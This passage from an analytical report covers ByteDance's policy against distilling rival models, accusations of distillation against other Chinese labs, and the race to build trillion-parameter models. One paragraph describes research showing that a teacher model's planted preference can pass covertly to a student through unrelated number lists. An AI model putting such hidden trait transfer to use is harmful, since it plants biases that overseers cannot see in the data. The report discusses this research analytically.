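Zhu's prediction that distillation will soon lose its value is, on its own, a weak argument for abstaining now, because a company might as well use it while it still works. The prediction supports abstaining only when combined with the concern about lost skills, since a lab that relied on rival models would struggle once distillation stopped working.

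### Arguments that outlets added

Leiphone gave several further reasons for ByteDance's policy, without attributing them to Zhang or Zhu. One of them is wrong for the form of distillation at issue. Leiphone argued that a company that distils a rival's model inherits its vocabulary, the way the model splits text into tokens. This would be a handicap in Chinese, because a vocabulary designed for English may break a common Chinese phrase into many pieces. But a developer that collects the rival model's answers as text can split them with its own vocabulary before training. The problem arises mainly when the developer trains on full probabilities, which refer to the teacher's own tokens.

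Leiphone's claim that a student inherits the teacher's preferences is more plausible. A model trained on Claude's refusals will tend to refuse the same requests. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that preferences can even pass through text that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, so Seed would not face this hidden transfer from Claude. Its model would still pick up habits visible in the text, but further training can change those.

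Leiphone also warned of model collapse, citing a conclusion from Meta research that even one synthetic example in a thousand can be harmful. If that held for training in general, synthetic text from ByteDance's own models would be as much of a problem as distillation.

### What abstaining costs

Employees told The Information that some people at ByteDance see the refusal to distil as one reason its language models have fallen behind those of other Chinese labs. They may be right, but a team with disappointing results also has a motive to favour this explanation.

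Some AI researchers describe distillation as a quick start that takes a model to 90 points out of 100. They think a lab should copy what others have worked out and save its own effort for the last ten points. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, reports a compatible result. When a good teacher model exists, distillation produces a better student model than ordinary pre-training does with the same computation, but ordinary training catches up given enough data and computation. ByteDance has a great deal of both by Chinese standards but less than the American labs, so it would benefit more from the quick start.

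Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also defended distillation. Nvidia sells chips to labs on both sides of the dispute, so he has a commercial reason not to condemn a method that many customers use.

ByteDance may find it harder to make up time lost in the market than time lost in research. When programmers use a model, its developer can see which tasks they bring, where the model fails and which corrections they accept, and can train on that data. Zhu acknowledged that the leading foreign labs receive more valuable data of this kind. 陈 and 高 reported that annualised revenue at two Chinese developers had passed $1 billion for Zhipu and $300 million for Moonshot because their models had become good at programming. ByteDance loses some useful feedback with each customer who moves to them.

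ByteDance is better protected than a start-up would be. Doubao's many users stay for reasons other than programming, and ByteDance's own engineers can give feedback from using its models at work. One person at the company told LatePost that Seedance had shown how readily users move to the most capable product. If so, a late but superior language model could win customers back, though they could leave again when a rival improved.

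According to 邓 and 张, Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance was not certain to reach the front, and that failure could leave it in a very weak position or do it serious harm.

### The accusations against other Chinese labs

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee.

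That same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the three developers from network addresses, request details and information from other companies. The last column below assumes an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange.

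| Lab | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 26 billion |

These are small amounts of text. Moonshot's 7 billion tokens would be less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion it used to pre-train K2. Long programming sessions could raise the average to tens of thousands of tokens per exchange, but the total would still be far below the several trillion tokens in Zhu's example.

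Small amounts of another model's output can still matter in post-training. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, up from 8. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab gained, which depends on the questions it asked and on how good its base model already was.

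Anthropic later accused Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) as well. The most serious charge came from the US government in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. According to Sunil, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used an internal platform that kept changing its access routes to avoid detection, and servers in Thailand with Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China.

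Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 in July, which left too little time for Fable's outputs to have much effect on K3's pre-training. If the allegation is true, Moonshot must have used those outputs in post-training, on a base model it had largely finished by then.

DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages, some of which contain text generated by other companies' models. The Next Web reported that China disputes the claims about K3 and has made counter-claims. Leiphone, defending the Chinese companies, wrote that Anthropic had itself distilled OpenAI's models and trained on pirated books. It named no source for the distillation claim. The claim about pirated books has firmer support,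 since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors.

Anthropic's evidence is mainly its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the models in question and has argued for tighter export controls on China. But it gave specific numbers for named companies, and those companies could sue or embarrass it if they could show the numbers were false.

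Anthropic has accused five other Chinese developers of distilling Claude, but not ByteDance. This is some evidence that ByteDance did not distil Claude on a large scale. It is not evidence about whether ByteDance distilled open-weight models, which it could do on its own servers without anyone else noticing.

### Whether outsiders could check ByteDance's claim

Sunil cited unnamed analysts who thought the pledge would be hard for outsiders to verify. ByteDance has not publicly explained how it enforces the rule, and Luo's account of internal checks relies on anonymous sources.

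Outsiders can at least repeat the test that ByteDance reportedly ran on itself in 2023 and compare Doubao's answers with those of other models. In a similar study, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to misstate who had made them, and measured how closely the models' answers resembled one another. Most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation, and the exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao.

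That result is good evidence for ByteDance, but it is old. The researchers tested a Doubao model released well before Seed 2.1, and before the later debates in which more of Seed's researchers wanted to distil. The web is also full of text from ChatGPT and Claude, so a model trained on enough of it may give the wrong name for itself even if its developer never collected their answers.

A watermark would give clearer evidence. A developer can make its model favour certain word choices in a pattern that readers do not notice but a computer can detect. Sander and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model picks up traces of the pattern. In favourable conditions, they could detect the traces with high confidence when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. But only someone who knows the pattern can look for it, so Anthropic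 or OpenAI would have to run the test, and they could do so only if they had watermarked their outputs.

None of these methods could prove that ByteDance avoided distillation completely. The *s1* experiment needed just 1,000 examples, and a few thousand well-chosen answers among trillions of tokens might leave no trace outsiders could find. ByteDance itself may not know whether it did. Zhu said that Seed buys data, and a supplier could have used Claude to write some of it, just as managers suspected their own annotators of using GPT in 2023.

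An auditor with access to Seed's training data and records could settle more of the question, for example by tracing the source of each collection of post-training examples. No report mentions such an audit. If ByteDance released the new model's weights, outsiders could study its output probabilities as well as its text, which would make the comparisons more sensitive. Even then, finding no signs of distillation would not rule it out, because a careful developer could have hidden them.

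## The contest among Chinese labs to build larger models

ByteDance refused to distil other companies' models, which would have been the fastest way to improve its own, and by August 2026 several Chinese competitors had better language models. 陈 and 高 reported that this was one reason ByteDance was discussing a much larger model. Seed could keep chasing its competitors with models of similar size, or it could try to take the lead by going straight to a model several times larger.

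### How the largest Chinese models grew

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters, in April 2026, according to a summary of a South China Morning Post article by the Russian technology site Ferra.ru. Alibaba and others had already passed that mark. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its weights are public.

Meituan followed in June with a trillion-parameter model that it trained and ran entirely on Chinese chips, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). This was presumably LongCat-2.0, which is the same size as V4-Pro. It is stronger evidence than ByteDance's much smaller Seed-OSS that a company can pre-train a very large model on Chinese hardware.

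Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 on 17 July, the opening day of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. K3 is three quarters larger than V4-Pro. Moonshot published its weights and a technical report ten days after the release. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third for overall intelligence in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's price was about a third of Fable 5's.

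In the same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has slightly fewer parameters than K3, and promised to publish its weights soon. 智东西 wrote in August that K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max trailed Fable 5 only in some areas.

In June, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) linked the growth in model size to lower costs and enthusiastic investors, and noted that Chinese developers were still competing hard on price. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared three new competitors to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. These are apparently the games company miHoyo, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan.

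### Whether other labs were building models of Fable 5's size

The Financial Times cited industry insiders who said that several Chinese labs were training models about as large as Fable 5, which outsiders estimate has roughly 5 trillion parameters. According to 智东西, the newspaper described ByteDance as making one of the boldest bets among them.

Reports by 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), 人民日报 and 第一财经 describe seven notable language models from October to early December.

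| Model | Developer | Released | Main change or selling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 17 October | Lower cost per task |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 19 October | Lower cost per task |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 24 October | More post-training, same size as K3 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | November | Long documents, long tasks and research |
| LongCat-2.5 | Meituan | November | Faster, cheaper operation on Chinese chips |
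| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | November | Programming and agents, with a limit on size |
| M4 | MiniMax | About 1 December | Less memory per token |

None of these developers promoted its new model as larger than K3. On 21 November, People's Daily still described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world, so nobody had published the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model by then. A developer could have released a closed model that large without disclosing its size.

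The insiders may still have been right, because a lab pre-training such a model in August would probably not have finished post-training and testing it by December. 虎嗅 also learned that Moonshot plans to enlarge its next flagship, although the company has warned that major releases may now take longer because of the chip shortage.

### ByteDance's language models in 2026

Seed had trouble enlarging its models even before the reported jump. In the second half of 2025, training of the next Doubao model became unstable as its size grew, and for a time Seed could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the model's design and training data, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* from Leiphone (雷峰网), which credited LatePost for this account. They finished in time to release Seed 2.0 just before the Spring Festival in February 2026.

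ByteDance's staff thought well of Seed 2.0 at first because it coped with a surge of holiday users, but the market's response was muted. 陈 and 高 explained that Anthropic had meanwhile won over programmers and business customers with its Opus models, and that Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly ahead of Seed in programming. Zhang Yiming personally recruited Guo Daya, a leading DeepSeek researcher, and ByteDance put Guo in charge of its programming research.

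Seed 2.1 followed on 23 June in two versions, Pro and Turbo. ByteDance said that, of the models it compared, Pro scored highest on GDPval, a test of real work tasks, and was among the leaders on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks. 杨 reported that the company stressed that the second test was very new, so developers had had little time to tune their models for it. This makes the result more credible, but ByteDance chose which results to publish and had built several of the other tests itself.

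Outside rankings were less favorable to ByteDance. AI商业评论 wrote on 15 August that Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st on a global ranking of language models, with K3 second and Qwen 3.8-Max fourth. It did not name the ranking, but Leiphone had reported the same places for K3 and Seed 2.1 Pro, citing Artificial Analysis. Xinhua put K3 third on that firm's tests in late July, so the reports probably used different dates or lists. Such lists often include several models from one company, so fewer than 20 companies may have been ahead of ByteDance.

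The ranking is almost four months old. ByteDance has not released a successor to Seed 2.1, while several competitors have released new models, so its position has more likely fallen than risen.

#### What executives have admitted

On 6 August, the day of LatePost's report, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company's language models had fallen somewhat further behind the leading foreign ones. According to AI商业评论, Liang also denied that outside pressure had led ByteDance to build its own models, and said the company wanted to lay a good technical foundation and accept that the rewards would come later.

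Liang was speaking to employees, but Zhu Wenjia, who manages post-training at Seed, made a similar admission in public in December. In the text that 王 reproduced, Zhu said that ByteDance was still a fairly long way behind the leading foreign labs in this wave of AI. Zhu attributed this partly to their head start in research and engineering, and acknowledged that AI had improved at programming faster than Seed expected.

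These admissions are good evidence that the gap is real, because executives have little reason to invent a weakness. Liang also used the admission to ask staff for patience, and Zhu used it to argue for concentrating ByteDance's resources on one very large model. Zhu said that, for the same reason, ByteDance had not invested in any other company that builds general-purpose models.

#### Video

ByteDance's position in video is much stronger. 陈 and 高 wrote that after Seedance 2.0 was released in February, people in the industry quickly came to regard it as the world's best video-generating model. On 31 July, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which can generate 30 seconds of video at a time, according to DoNews.

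Seedance also brings in annualised revenue of $2 billion, or about 13.5 billion yuan, according to AI商业评论. But growth slowed from the second quarter as demand from makers of short dramas levelled off. In June the Doubao models, which include Seedance, were processing 180 trillion tokens a day, short of the 250 trillion to 300 trillion ByteDance had planned. Volcano Engine, its cloud business, was targeting revenue of more than 40 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 15 billion in 2025. If video grows more slowly, ByteDance needs more revenue from language models to reach that target, and businesses will not pay much for a model that programmers consider second-rate.

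### Why Seed might prefer a jump to a chase

If Seed built another model of about K3's size, it would have to beat Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek at training methods they had practised for longer. With a model several times larger, it could use its main advantage of having more computing power than any other Chinese company. A person close to Seed compared this plan to a gamble.

陈 and 高 traced the idea to a phrase often used about ByteDance, 大力出奇迹, which roughly means "great force works miracles". In 2012 the new company released 13 apps, and two of them, Toutiao and a joke-sharing app, attracted large audiences. In 2016 it launched three competing short-video apps, including Douyin.

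The comparison is weaker than it looks because the large language model would be a single expensive bet, while in those years ByteDance made many small ones, dropped the failures and put more money into the successes. ByteDance also used to limit the damage from a wrong choice by having several teams compete on the same problem, a practice Seed's managers are trying to end.

Seedance is a closer precedent, as ByteDance kept enlarging it when most competitors had stopped. A former member of Seed told LatePost that ByteDance's culture might not suit innovation but was very well suited to solving set problems. 陈 and 高 similarly described the language model as the next problem to solve.

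ByteDance's competitors are still developing their language models, however. 陈 and 高 wrote that building larger models had become the consensus in the industry, so ByteDance would need to scale further or sooner than its competitors to gain an advantage.

### The premises of the bet

ByteDance's plan makes sense only if a larger model is still much more capable, competitors take some time to match its size, and the company can afford to run it.

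#### Size still pays

Zhu defended this premise in December. According to Wang's text, Zhu conceded that small models may do well on everyday tasks but argued that they soon reach a limit on unusual ones. An everyday task might be summarising an email, and an unusual one might be repairing a program in a language few people use. Zhu concluded that Seed could not avoid scaling up.

Moonshot gave the same reason for K3. A representative told the Global Times that more parameters can raise the upper limit of a model's ability (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*). Both companies had large models to promote, but they were also willing to use a lot of scarce computing power on the idea.

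Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, is the best evidence that a model can improve without getting larger. It came out 99 days after K3, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters and no new pre-training. Moonshot trained K3 further with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of fields. 虎嗅 reported that its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index rose from about 44 to about 55, while its price fell by about a third.

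K3.1 Pro also did better than K3 in real use. Agent Arena, a ranking of AI agents, estimates how much better or worse than average a model does from signs of success or failure in users' sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average, based on more than 17,500 sessions, compared with 0.9% for K3. 邹 (2026), in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited a Moonshot test of factual accuracy in which the share of false statements fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. This result is the weakest of these, because Moonshot designed and ran the test.

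China Telecom limited the size of its model, Xing4.1-Preview. An agent may call a model hundreds of times in a row, so a small delay in each call can make the whole task very slow. The company therefore decided in advance to use fewer than 300 billion parameters in total and fewer than 20 billion for any one token. The finished model is about a tenth of K3's size.

It still came third on two lists that the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE published in November, according to 量子位. On the agent list it scored 96.2, 0.4 points behind the leader, but such a small gap near the top of the scale is weak evidence of which model is better. The programming list is more informative, because Xing4.1-Preview scored 73.3 there and the next model, a small version of DeepSeek's V4, was ten points behind.

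These results show that a developer can greatly improve a model without adding parameters, but not that adding parameters is useless. Moonshot began with the largest open base model in the world, and the same reinforcement learning might have achieved less with a smaller one. Its plan to enlarge the next flagship suggests that it expects to need both size and reinforcement learning. A 10-trillion-parameter ByteDance model with equally good post-training could well be better than K3.1 Pro.

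The objection is stronger for time and chips. ByteDance cannot use the same chips for pre-training and reinforcement learning at once. If it takes a year to train and release the large model, a competitor working at Moonshot's recent pace could improve its existing model three times in the meantime. Those improvements may get smaller each time, but ByteDance would still have to beat the models of 2027 rather than just K3.

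#### Competitors will not follow soon

ByteDance has the largest reserves of computing power in China, according to 陈 and 高, so other Chinese companies may find it hard to copy such a large model quickly. A lead in size can also last for months. More than four months after K3's release, no other developer had published a larger open model.

The past growth of Moonshot's models gives a rough idea of how long ByteDance's lead might last. K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. If Moonshot kept growing its models 2.8-fold a year, the time t, in years after July 2026, that it would need to reach 10 trillion is given by

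2.8 trillion × 2.8ᵗ = 10 trillion

t ≈ 1.24

Moonshot would reach 5 trillion parameters in about February 2027 and 10 trillion in about October 2027. Even if ByteDance releases its model fairly quickly, it would come out in early 2027. A 10-trillion-parameter model released then might lead Moonshot by most of a year, but one with 5 trillion, LatePost's minimum, might have almost no lead.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the American export rule of November may slow Moonshot more than ByteDance. But the insiders who spoke to the Financial Times said that several labs were already working on models of about 5 trillion parameters. The case for a trend is therefore much stronger if ByteDance builds the largest version reported.

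Foreign competitors do not have to follow ByteDance, because some have probably built models this large already. Outside estimates of the size of Anthropic's Mythos 5 overlap with the range reported for ByteDance's model. A model this large might put ByteDance ahead of other Chinese labs, but the company would mostly be catching up with foreign ones.

#### ByteDance can afford to serve the model

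K3.1 Pro's prices give an idea of what customers might pay for a large model. Moonshot charges 13 yuan per million input tokens and 68 yuan per million output tokens, 邹 reported. 虎嗅 calculated that sending a million tokens and receiving a million costs 16 times as much as with MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, or with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash during off-peak hours.

If ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter model used the same share of its parameters for each token as K3, it would do about 3.6 times as much computation per token. If prices rose in proportion, ByteDance would have to charge

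13 × 3.6 ≈ 47 yuan per million input tokens

68 × 3.6 ≈ 245 yuan per million output tokens

That is about eight times what ByteDance charges for Doubao 2.1 Pro. A model with 5 trillion parameters would cost about four times as much as Doubao 2.1 Pro. The company could accept a lower profit or find ways to run the model more efficiently, but it could not easily offer such a model free to the Doubao app's 200 million daily users.

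AI商业评论 argued that ByteDance was already losing a lot of money on those users. It put Doubao's computing costs at tens of millions of yuan a day and its revenue at less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on online shopping, and said that Seedance's revenue roughly covered those costs. That is consistent with Seedance's revenue of 13.5 billion yuan a year, or about 37 million a day. But AI商业评论 gave no source for Doubao's costs, and the comparison leaves out what ByteDance spends on running Seedance.

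ByteDance introduced paid Doubao subscriptions in May, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan. Some users complained on social media about being charged for a chatbot they considered stupid. A better model might persuade more people to pay. Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Huxiu. Moonshot released K3 between those dates, and gave the revenue figure to investors before a planned stock-market listing. The increase suggests that customers will pay more for a clearly better model, though other things may have contributed to it.

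Even so, some K3.1 Pro users reported that a single task with its 3D-modelling tool had used up their entire allowance.

ByteDance can bear such costs more easily than Moonshot because it earns large profits from other businesses. Zhao Qi, who heads Doubao, told staff in August that the market was big enough that the company need not worry about its return, though revenue still mattered. ByteDance could reserve the large model for paying customers and difficult tasks. It could also train smaller Doubao models on the large model's outputs, which its reported rule on distillation allows. ByteDance can probably do more to make this premise true than either of the other two.

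### What a larger model would mean for the gap with the United States

Analysts have mostly discussed China's large models as a group, and few have tried to predict the effect of ByteDance's project. According to Ferra.ru's summary of the South China Morning Post's June article, Chinese developers were trying to narrow the gap with American companies, which were also enlarging their models. The analysts cited in the summary saw a general move in China towards models with trillions of parameters, the ability to process up to millions of tokens at once, and designs suited to Chinese chips.

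Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that the new models could help to bridge a global "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, which open-weight models might narrow by being cheap. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, pointed to usage on the platform OpenRouter, where developers sent 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November. That put China first for the 29th week in a row. But price affects usage as much as ability does, and many customers of the leading American labs buy from them directly rather than through OpenRouter.

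If ByteDance keeps its large model closed, as it has kept most of its language models, the model will add little to the kind of influence that Xinhua and People's Daily described. Its effect on the gap with the United States would then depend on how capable it is.

Test results are mixed on how close K3.1 Pro, the best open Chinese model, has come to the leading closed models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Agent Arena's much broader sample of real sessions, it ranked only 13th among all models, though first among open ones. 金融界's *月之暗面发布新一代开源大模型，总参数2.8万亿、开源模型智能指数居首* (2026) concluded from several tests that it was close to the leading closed models, but the Agent Arena ranking alone would probably suggest a larger gap.

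第一财经 argued in December that parameter count alone no longer decides the competition, and that data, training methods, chips and engineering have to improve together. One of its examples is MiniMax's M4. MiniMax redesigned how the model stores intermediate results, which cut the memory needed for each token to a quarter and, by the company's own account, made the model write eight times as fast. An American export rule that limits the number of chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to seek such savings, whereas a 10-trillion-parameter model would increase ByteDance's need for chips.

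ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, does not seem to expect one large model to close the gap either. If the model reported in August succeeds, ByteDance could release it in 2027, but Zhang reportedly expects to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2029 at the earliest.
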